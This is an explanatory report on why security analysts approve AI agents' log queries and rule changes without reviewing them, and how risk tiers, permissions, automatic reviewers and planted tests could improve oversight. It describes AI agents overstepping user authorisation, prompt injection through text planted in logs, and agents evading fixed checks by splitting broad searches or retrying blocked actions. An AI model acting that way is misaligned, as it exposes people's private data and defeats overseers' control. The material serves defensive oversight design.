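The last row matches the earlier example of 200 alerts with five queries each. Even if reviewers caught 54% of the harmful queries in that case, more than 400 a year would run.

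The share of proposals that are harmful is the least certain number, and it depends on what a team counts as harm. Searches that cover more people than necessary could easily make up one in 40 proposals. Searches that an intruder prompted through planted text should be far rarer, but each could do much more damage. A single catch rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and reviewers may stop harmful searches that look harmless less often than obvious ones.

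The catch rate may also fall during the day. If one analyst reviewed all 200 proposals in a single session and blocked 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 and 5% of those after that, the average catch rate would be 8%. The team would then stop about 15 harmful proposals a year instead of 25.

Rule changes are less frequent, but a bad one lasts longer. If agents proposed ten changes a week and one in 40 was harmful, a team would face 13 harmful changes a year. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would stop about two of them, and the other 11 would go live.

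## Why do analysts approve without reviewing?

An analyst who approves a bad query may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the problem, and the log records the same approval in both cases. Researchers have measured several causes of careless approval, but mostly in studies of students, office tasks and online volunteers. Few of the experiments below involved security analysts.

### The hundredth prompt looks like the first

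Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. It is probably the best-documented cause of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people unconsciously compare each warning with a mental model of earlier ones and pay less attention if the two match.

The researchers built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three Android apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including charging the user's credit card and recording from the microphone at any time. Every student had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store so that the danger would seem real.

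The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The 55 students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For the other 47, the warnings kept changing in appearance, and the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%. Students were also more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings, so attention seems to recover somewhat overnight.

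In this experiment, the listed permissions changed from app to app even when the warning's appearance stayed the same, much as query text changes inside an identical approval prompt. Analysts may also see many more prompts than the students, who each saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. An analyst with 200 proposals a day would pass that number within three hours.

But the students were rating unfamiliar apps for course credit and up to $40, and the apps were harmless, so ignoring a warning had no consequences. Some students may have learned that the warnings meant nothing. An analyst whose approvals never seem to cause trouble could learn the same lesson.

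*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on 25.4 million security warnings shown during ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a site's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. The most common certificate warnings, 56% of the total, were for certificates from an issuer the browser didn't trust. Users clicked through 82% of these, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 57% of those, half within 2.7 seconds.

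This pattern fits habituation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control how many warnings each person saw. Also, many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured sites, so clicking through them quickly may be reasonable.

Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings in Chrome, but most users heeded the other five types of warning they studied. Firefox users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings and only about 7% of malware warnings. Later writers sometimes overstate the problem. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems and note that a single coding task can trigger dozens. They compare these prompts to browser certificate warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time, a higher rate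 than Akhawe and Felt measured in either browser.

### Bad proposals are rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when finding them is their only task. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target such as a tool. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

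People may miss rare targets because they come to expect nothing and answer "absent" too readily, or because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested the role of attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. However, the participants judged their own attention, and a target that appears in 10% of displays is more common than a harmful query.

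In the closest test to security work, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. However, at 1%, each participant saw only about three attacks, and the task was not analysts' work.

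The same paradox would apply to a better agent. It would make fewer bad proposals, but the analyst may catch a smaller share of them. This may partly explain why the coding testers described earlier did so much worse than participants in the other approval experiments.

Some kinds of bad query are also much rarer than others. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an analyst who rejects over-broad searches every day could keep noticing long time windows but miss the one search that an intruder prompted through planted text.

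Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed it. But they were searching images, where the target is visible to anyone who looks in the right place. A query that filters on the wrong column has no such target, so reviewing it is already harder. The rarity of errors would make it harder still, by an amount that image experiments can't predict.

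### The agent is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a machine too little because it normally works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An analyst who approves an agent's queries while investigating another alert works under these conditions.

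Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied two kinds of first failure after a run of correct performance. The machine can give wrong advice, or it can fail to give advice that the person needed. In query review, the agent might propose a search of Dana Reyes's sent mail with the wrong dates, or never propose a search of her mailbox rules. An approval prompt gives the analyst a chance to object to the wrong dates, but no prompt appears for a search that the agent didn't propose.

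The best evidence on security analysts is still Bono's phishing trial, in which analysts often accepted the agent's verdict when it wrongly called an email safe. However, they were judging emails rather than queries.

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews research on security teams. It describes over-reliant analysts as failing to look for information that would confirm or contradict the machine's output. As a literature review, it supports the concern but doesn't measure how often this happens.

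A good record makes people check automation less. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites research in which people questioned automation less once they believed it was right at least 70% of the time. Elastic reports accuracy well above that level for its triage agents. The 70% figure comes second-hand from health care, so security teams shouldn't treat it as a precise limit.

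The approval role may also suit analysts badly. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about handling incidents. The analysts preferred to do the work entirely themselves or automate it fully rather than share it with a machine. An approval gate is a form of shared work, and analysts who would rather let the agent run alone can get nearly the same result by approving everything. However, the survey measured only preferences, not whether analysts actually do this.

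### The queue was full already

Even an attentive analyst who distrusts the agent may not have time to review its proposals. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) write in *Humans and Automation* that automated tools have increased the number of alerts, and that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and not acting on critical ones. These self-reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

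Approval requests add to that load. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time with the best prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, the 1,000 daily requests in the earlier example would take more than nine hours.

Unlike habituation, overload doesn't go away with rest. A team of fresh analysts would face the same nine hours of work. Unless the team cuts the number of requests or adds staff, analysts have to save time somewhere, and skimming is the easiest way.

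### Reading a query properly can take as long as writing it

Analysts who don't know the query language can still read a prompt, but they may read KQL as if it were English. Suppose the agent looks for forged invoices in Dana's mail and filters the subject lines like this:

```kusto
| where Subject has "invoice"
```

A query that uses `has` to search email subjects for "invoice" misses a message with the subject "Overdue invoices", because `has` matches whole words. The operator `contains` would find it. An analyst who doesn't know the difference could study the query for ten minutes and still approve a result that wrongly indicates no threat.

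It's unclear how many analysts are in this position. The requests that eSentire's analysts sent to GPT-4 suggest that even working analysts often want help with technical text. But analysts who asked for an explanation of a command may have been able to work it out alone, and their requests are little evidence of how well they understand queries.

Even for analysts who know the query language, checking a query takes most of the work of writing it. They have to decide what evidence would answer the question, remember which table holds it, and compare that with what the agent wrote. In the SQL experiment by Ipeirotis and Zheng, people who checked generated queries were faster but tended to get more answers wrong, so they may have saved some of that time by skipping checks.

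If we assume a modest three minutes to check a query properly, checking five queries takes 15 minutes per alert. That is about as long as analysts in the SOC that Li and colleagues studied needed to investigate an alert by hand. Careful review of every query would therefore use up most or all of the time the agent was supposed to save. When a manager expects both careful review and a large time saving, analysts can't deliver both, and they will probably favor whichever one the manager measures.

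### Each query looks harmless

Suppose an agent investigating Dana's account proposes three searches over an afternoon:

1. Count her mail by the recipient's domain. One of the domains belongs to an employment lawyer.
2. List the files she has opened this month. Several are her own performance reviews.
3. Show when she was away from her computer during working hours.

Each query is a reasonable step if somebody may have taken over the account, and covers one person for a short period. Although no single prompt shows it, the queries together show that Dana is probably preparing a complaint against her employer, which has nothing to do with the intrusion.

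To review the third request, the analyst would have to remember the results of the first two. Between requests they return to other alerts, and after a shift change a colleague may approve the last query without having seen the others. Wang, Li and Tian describe developers switching in the same way between their own work and a coding agent's requests.

The same thing can happen with a false all-clear. The agent proposes searching the sign-ins, the sent mail and the attachments, and the analyst approves all three queries. Each query is sensible, but none of them covers forwarding rules.

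The best evidence is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which some volunteers approved such requests even when the prompt showed the combined effect of the earlier steps. An analyst who sees only the latest query has less information to judge by. The experiment may also understate the difficulty, because the volunteers saw a short, prepared log, whereas a real investigation can run to dozens of queries.

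### A rejection costs time now

When an analyst rejects a query, the investigation stops while the agent tries again. If an employee's mailbox is under attack, everyone on the shift notices the delay. The harm from approving a bad query is uncertain, may appear months later, and may never be traced to the analyst who approved it.

Pan argues in *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads*, a personal blog post, that users learn to approve requests if rejecting them creates work and approving them doesn't. He offers no experiment, but the arithmetic supports him. If one proposal in 400 is harmful, as assumed earlier, and each check takes three minutes, the team spends 20 hours on checks per harmful proposal in the queue, and even a careful reader will miss some of the harmful ones.

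The employer may consider 20 hours well spent if it avoids exposing everyone's mail or missing an intruder, but the analyst has to work more slowly, and nobody can see the harm that didn't happen. Pan also points out that the record looks the same whether a person thought for 90 seconds or dismissed the prompt at once. A supervisor who reads the log therefore can't credit the analyst who reviewed carefully.

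*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. The task was visual search, but the results suggest that better incentives for analysts would help, though they would not make up for the rarity of bad proposals.

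Pan warns that attackers can also exploit approval prompts, because an attacker who influences what the agent proposes benefits when the reviewer has stopped reading.

### Careless reviewers or a design that produces them?

An incident can be partly due to the analyst who approved the query or rule change, because people differ in how well they do the same task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets, so a team could reasonably prefer them as reviewers.

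Changing the prompt can greatly affect how people respond, which would be surprising if carelessness were the main cause. In the app store experiment, Vance and colleagues randomly assigned students to a fixed or a changing warning, and after three weeks the two groups' refusal rates differed by 21 percentage points. Chance differences in character are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people also blocked more bad requests when the prompt gave them better information.

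The students also cared about the danger that many of them had been clicking past. When the experiment ended, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the harmless ones at 2.0.

The browser figures support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, but people choose their own browser, and the two products differed in more than the wording of their warnings. Chrome blocked some important sites outright instead of offering a choice, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox remembered users' exceptions, so they saw fewer repeat warnings.

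*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a study of Airbus and Boeing designs that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. If pilots are susceptible, an analyst at the end of a night shift very likely is too.

For routine prompts, the evidence therefore favours blaming the design of the approval process rather than the analyst. If a team replaces a careless reviewer but keeps the same 200 prompts a day, the new reviewer will probably also start approving without reviewing. Blaming the analyst is fairer in narrower cases, such as when someone has the skill, the time and a readable diff but still approves a rule change without opening it.

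### What could training change?

Training can teach analysts what `has` does, which table records mailbox rules, and what an empty result does not prove. It could also show them the agent's past mistakes, so that their trust better matches its record. PSQH reports that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias, which is another reason to teach the query language.

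Knowing what to reject doesn't by itself stop habituation. The students in the app store experiment had all passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions, yet those who saw the fixed warning still accepted 45% of the risky apps.

Technically skilled users can be more likely to click through security warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, whom they assume to be more skilled on average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. However, Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did.

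Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn't enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) reports that phishing training made little difference in a study of nearly 20,000 health workers at the University of California, San Diego. Those workers weren't analysts, and a generic phishing course is very different from practice on a team's own queries. But the result is a reason to doubt that an annual reminder to "review carefully" would do much.

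The table gives a judgement for each cause. The last column lists who was studied in the main evidence, because most of that evidence comes from outside security work.

| Cause | Could training reduce it? | Who took part in the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Little. The students knew the rule and still stopped following it. | Students and browser users |
| Rare bad proposals | Little. Trained screeners and radiologists miss rare targets too. | Volunteers searching images or email |
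| Automation bias | Partly, by showing analysts where the agent fails. | Security analysts judging emails |
| Alert overload | No. It is a shortage of time. | Security analysts' own reports |
| Not knowing the query language | Yes. | No direct test on analysts |
| Slow checking | Partly. Practice makes reading faster, but the analyst must still work out what the query should find. | People who know SQL |
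| Harm spread over several queries | Partly. Analysts can learn to ask what is missing, but they can't recall steps they never saw. | Volunteers judging agent requests |
| Rejection costs more than approval | No. The employer sets the targets. | Volunteers rewarded for finding targets |

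## What makes review work better, or makes it unnecessary?

A team whose analysts approve queries without reading them can ask for fewer approvals, have software review proposals first, or help analysts review the remaining proposals better. Asking for fewer approvals probably saves the most time. The evidence comes mainly from coding agents, everyday tasks and airport screening. No published experiment appears to have tested these remedies on analysts who approve log queries.

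### Sort queries by the harm they could do

AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk. Read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and riskier actions such as deleting data or sending messages outside the company need stricter approval, sometimes from several people.

Under that scheme the ninety-day search of everybody's mail would run without approval, because it only reads data. So a security team also has to sort searches by what they can expose. Software can get most of the facts needed for this from the query text. For example, a query could run without approval if it names one person, covers at most seven days and returns no private columns.

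The rule needs some flexibility. An agent investigating the odd sign-in to Dana Reyes's account should check whether anyone signed in to other accounts from the same network address. That query searches all 2,000 employees' accounts but returns only those with sign-ins from that address, so the rule could accept a specific address in place of a name.

AWS also suggests considering circumstances such as the time of day and how often the agent makes a request. Searching forty mailboxes in an hour is unusual, even though searching one is ordinary.

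AWS says the software that sorts the requests should follow fixed rules, because text planted in the logs could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules can still miss a broad search if an agent splits it into 2,000 narrow ones that each pass, so the software has to count the people and data covered by all the searches in an investigation.

AWS gives no measurements to support its advice, though practitioners give similar advice. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent should have less authority when its actions are harder to reverse. He suggests that a company's leaders might accept mistakes in one or two percent of automatic actions, with staff reversing them by hand. That is reasonable for cutting a laptop off from the network, but not for an action that could expose 2,000 people's mail, because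 nobody can reverse the exposure.

### Put the limits in permissions and budgets

Slankamenac says an agent should not have permission for an action that really matters unless that permission comes with an approval step. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, advises giving an AI agent no more privilege than the team's most junior threat hunter would get.

In Dana's case, the agent's account could be allowed to read sign-in records at any time but have no access to mail until an analyst approves a mail search. The software could then give the account access to Dana's mailbox for an hour.

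A data cap works similarly, with software comparing a query's estimated size to a limit before the query runs. The trimmed Dana query reads 8.4 gigabytes and the broad one 108, so a 10-gigabyte limit would separate them. Large tables need their own limits, because one day of program-launch records could exceed 10 gigabytes. A budget for the whole investigation, such as 50 gigabytes and three people, also stops an agent that sends many small queries.

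These limits take little work once the team has set them up, but they can hide evidence. If the agent lacks access or reaches a cap, the search tool should return an error with the reason, never an empty table. The agent's final report should also list every search the software refused.

### Approve the plan instead of every query

An agent can propose its whole investigation at the start. For Dana, the plan might cover her sign-ins, sent mail and mailbox rules for seven days, with a limit of 50 gigabytes. The analyst approves the plan once, and the software runs every query that fits it and stops at the first one that doesn't. With 200 alerts a day, the team would review 200 plans instead of 1,000 queries.

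A plan also lets the analyst judge the searches as a group. The analyst may notice that no search covers forwarding rules, or that three harmless-looking searches would together reveal Dana's dispute with her employer.

People don't seem to review plans well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 online participants to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and three of its six plans were flawed. Participants who couldn't edit the plans mostly trusted them, whether or not they were sound. Between 81% and 97% trusted each sound plan, and only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one.

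Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. One flawed plan combined two currency transactions in one step, and the agent always missed one of them. When participants could edit the plan, 10% to 13% of the runs succeeded. But some participants damaged sound plans. On an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

The participants had to learn the system's rule of one action per step, so they may have missed flaws that an analyst would notice in a plan for familiar logs. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on plan approval alone.

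Even a sound plan can go wrong when the agent carries it out. In a trip-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Participants who could check each action got the right result in 22% to 23% of runs, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues of people checking an agent's work, participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers tried three summaries. Participants found errors least often with a flowchart of the process and most often with a summary of the task's specification, though only 12 people took part.

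A plan for a log investigation should state what each search has to establish and which people and dates it may cover, not just list the steps. The limits on people and dates probably provide most of the protection, because the software enforces them even if the analyst barely reads the plan.

### Have software review the proposals first

The language model that reviews actions in Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code skips edits inside the user's project as well as file searches. Other actions, including calls to outside tools, go through up to two stages:

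1. The model gives a one-word answer: block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it blocks the action, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before it decides.

Most actions need only the quick check, which keeps the cost down. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts |
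|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage allows about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the quick check would block, but it also allows some dangerous ones. A security team could decide whether to use the slower stage for each type of search. If agents propose 40 searches of private mail a day, the quick check alone would wrongly block three or four of them, which the team might accept in order to miss fewer dangerous searches.

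In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not authorise it to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, an automatic reviewer of log searches could take "check Dana's account" as permission to read all her mail.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry. But a badly behaved agent also gets several attempts to find a version that passes.

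### How has the automatic reviewer changed since March?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or the API had to turn it on themselves. On 22 October, the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

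Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 17% for real overstepping.

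In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the automatic reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average even when the latest Claude models ran without permission checks.

Two newer features of the reviewer would be useful in a security team. It now treats some actions, such as sending secrets outside, as off-limits even if the user requests them. It also checks who can see the destination before the agent publishes code. A reviewer for log searches could check who can read a Slack channel before an agent posts its summary there.

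### Would this work for log searches?

Nobody appears to have published error rates for an automatic reviewer of log queries. Anthropic's standard rules cover actions such as sending internal data outside the organization, disabling logging and searching stored credentials for usable tokens. They don't appear to cover a query that includes too many employees, so a team would have to add a rule for that.

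An automatic reviewer of this kind would do little to prevent an agent from wrongly concluding that there was no attack. It doesn't receive the results of earlier searches, so it can't detect that a table is missing data from the relevant week or that an attacker's address is in another column.

AWS's warning about planted text also applies to a language model that reviews queries. Anthropic reduces the risk by withholding the results of the agent's tool calls from the reviewer, since most planted text would appear there. However, agents copy values from logs into their next query. If an intruder names a file "approved by the security team", that text could reach the reviewer inside a search for the file. Applying fixed rules first would be safer, with the model able to block more queries but not to approve any that the rules block.

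Suppose such a reviewer checks 1,000 log queries a day, one in 400 is harmful, and its error rates match the coding results for both stages. It would block about four harmless queries and two harmful ones a day. An analyst who looked only at the blocked queries would read six a day instead of 1,000, and about a third of them would be harmful, rather than one in 400. But the reviewer would let through about 155 harmful queries a year without anyone seeing them.

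In a security team, Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves would cover changes to live detection rules.

### Plant bad proposals among the real ones

Airport screeners also look for rare threats, and many airports test them during normal work. The X-ray system inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). When screeners spot the image, they learn at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

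Test images measure the catch rate, and they may also improve it by making threats less rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, the only one where threats were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

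A security team could create test proposals by changing one detail in real ones. The software might remove the line that names Dana, replace `RemoteIP` with `LocalIP`, or widen an exclusion from one program to its folder. If the analyst approves a test proposal, the software discards it and explains the mistake. The software must never run a test query or send the analyst's rejection to the agent as feedback on the real investigation.

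A team that runs two tests a day would have 50 results after 25 working days. If analysts caught 25 of the 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between 36% and 64%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the team has a serious problem, but ten tests per analyst would be too few to rank five analysts.

The tests take analysts' time and can annoy them, so the team should announce in advance that it uses tests. They also have to be realistic and varied. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the airport images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. If every planted query lacks a person's name, analysts may learn to check for a name and still approve queries that search the wrong table.

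### Make the analyst think before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can complete it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and chose a replacement. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

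| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing step added | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing steps helped, but people still did much better without the wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about as often with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). The three versions did not differ significantly from each other. Participants tended to do better against wrong advice when they trusted and liked the system less, so a team shouldn't choose a design by asking which analysts prefer.

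Before showing a log search query, the software could ask the analyst to type whose records they expect the agent to need and for which dates. An analyst who has just typed "Dana, last week" should more easily notice a query that covers 2,000 people and 90 days. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 1,000 queries a day would require more than eight hours of typing, so this makes sense only for the few queries that need careful review. Analysts may also start typing the same words every time.

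The evidence for asking reviewers questions about an agent's plan is weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people on AI-assisted writing tasks, some with an error planted in the plan. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the group that did neither task.

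The paper's statistics also conflict. The group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate in the raw results but the least accurate in the adjusted model. The model also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until they resolve this, the study gives a team little reason to add such questions.

Thinking more doesn't help much if the analyst runs the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed a defect, because they had run generic checks, gathered no evidence that would expose it, or misread the evidence they had.

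An analyst can check a log search by testing the query on an event they know happened. If Dana sent a message titled "Overdue invoices" on Tuesday, a search for her invoice mail should find it. If it doesn't, the query is wrong. This takes one extra search and tests the result directly, but it can't show that the query would find all her other invoice mail.

### Use a second reviewer, rotation and spot checks

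A second reviewer makes most sense for rule changes. If two people each catch half of the bad changes independently, together they catch 75%. If they tend to miss the same problems, and the second catches just 20% of what the first missed, they catch only 60% together.

Two analysts are less likely to make the same mistakes if the team gives them different jobs. For the Rollout exclusion, one could check the diff and the backtest while the other looks for a way to run an attack without triggering the changed rule. The second analyst should give an opinion before seeing the first one's decision. Otherwise, each may assume the other has done the careful work.

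Rotation gives reviewers a break from repeated prompts. In the app store experiment described earlier, people's attention recovered after a day or more without warnings. The coding testers did worse late in a session. Neither study tested rotation, and hourly swaps may not give reviewers enough time to recover their attention. Rotation can also make review worse if the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already searched, so the team should change reviewers between investigations.

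Spot checks can reveal mistakes after a query has run. If an analyst rechecks 5% of 1,000 daily queries, or 50 a day, and one query in 400 is harmful, the sample will contain a harmful one about every eight days. The analyst can see the query's results during the recheck, and can reopen an investigation that ended in a false all-clear. The team should draw more of the sample from investigations that found nothing, where a missed attack would otherwise stay hidden.

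### A policy for four kinds of action

The following policy combines these remedies. The exact limits are examples that a team would need to adjust to its own data.

| Action | Example | What the team requires |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow query | Dana's sign-ins for seven days | No approval. The software enforces the limits, the automatic reviewer can block the query, and an analyst rechecks 2% of these searches. |
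| Broad query | Everyone's sign-ins and mail for 90 days | The software returns it to the agent with the reason. If the agent argues that no narrower search would work, an analyst decides. |
| Query on private mail | Recipients of Dana's mail for a week | An analyst writes down what they expect, then approves the person, dates and columns once for the investigation. |
| Rule exclusion | Ignoring programs started from Rollout's folder | A pull request with a backtest and attack replay, two reviewers and an expiry date. |

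The software would return the original Dana query to the agent with a list of the limits it breaks. The agent might then propose a query for one week of Dana's mail without the subject lines. That query would go to an analyst because it would still show whom she wrote to.

The analyst can approve 30 days of Dana's mail instead of seven if the intruder may have got in earlier.

Cisco Talos recommends increasing an AI's independence in steps as it earns trust. A team could start by running the sorting rules in the background for a month while analysts continue to review everything. If analysts reject a query that the rules would have allowed, the team can fix the rules before relying on them.

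AWS says teams should be able to audit and revoke standing approvals. It also says riskier operations should either not qualify for a standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

### How many approvals would remain?

The figures in this estimate are invented. The team's 200 daily alerts lead to 1,000 queries: 900 narrow, 60 broad and 40 on private mail. When the software sends the 60 broad queries back to the agents, they narrow 48 of them enough to run without approval. The private-mail queries come from 20 investigations, and each investigation needs one approval. The agents also propose two rule exclusions a day.

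| Action | Proposals a day | Approvals if every proposal needs one | Approvals under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow query | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Broad query | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Query on private mail | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Rule exclusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 1,002 | 1,002 | 36 |

Exclusions need more approvals than before because each has two reviewers. Two planted tests would bring the number of decisions to 38 a day.

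If a query takes three minutes to review and an exclusion takes 20, approving everything would require more than 50 hours of work a day. Under the policy, the approvals and planted tests would take about three hours and the spot checks another hour. The estimate leaves out queries that the automatic reviewer passes to a person.

The result depends heavily on how often investigations need private mail. If 100 of the 200 alerts needed it instead of 20, the team would have 116 approvals a day and need about eight hours for all its review work.

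The policy also removes some of the protection that human review provides. If one in 400 of the narrow queries is harmful, about two harmful queries would run each day unless the limits or the automatic reviewer stopped them. People reviewing all 900 daily queries would stop about one harmful query every three days if they caught 13.6% of them, as the coding testers did.

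## Is approval worth keeping if reviewers miss most bad proposals?

Approval still has some value when reviewers miss most bad proposals, because they stop the rest. A reviewer can also supply the purpose of an investigation, take responsibility for searching a colleague's data, redirect the agent and leave a record of the decision. But approval can do harm if it is used to excuse access the agent shouldn't have, or if it leaves an analyst to take the blame.

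Nobody appears to have tested these arguments on security analysts. The work below mostly concerns coding agents, government algorithms and industrial accidents.

### Who knows what the investigation is for?

An agent may lack facts that a person has. Suppose Dana Reyes told a colleague last week that she would be working abroad. If the analyst on duty has heard about the trip, they can question the mail search before it starts.

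Wang, Li and Tian generalise this point. They call humans "the only available ground-truth oracle" for whether an agent's action matches the user's goals, and they argue as follows:

- A model that checks an agent's action has to compare it with the user's request, but requests are often vague. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle which files the agent may change.
- Some of the missing facts exist only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't supply them.
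- Planted text that deceives the agent may also deceive the model that checks it.
- A person who writes a rule or answers a prompt states their intention directly, so no model has to guess it.

The second point is the most convincing because better models don't weaken it. Wang, Li and Tian cite a software-engineering test in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. But that result supports letting agents ask questions more than it supports requiring approval, because an agent that asks "Was Dana travelling last week?" learns more from the answer than from a click on Allow.

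They also cite their survey of 21 production agent systems, all of which kept people in the security loop as of April 2026. That count includes systems where a person only writes a policy or sets limits in advance. Sixteen systems let people limit the agent's tools or data, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let people write policies. By their count, no system used a model to check the agent's actions against the user's request, and they take this as evidence that companies have found human participation more reliable.

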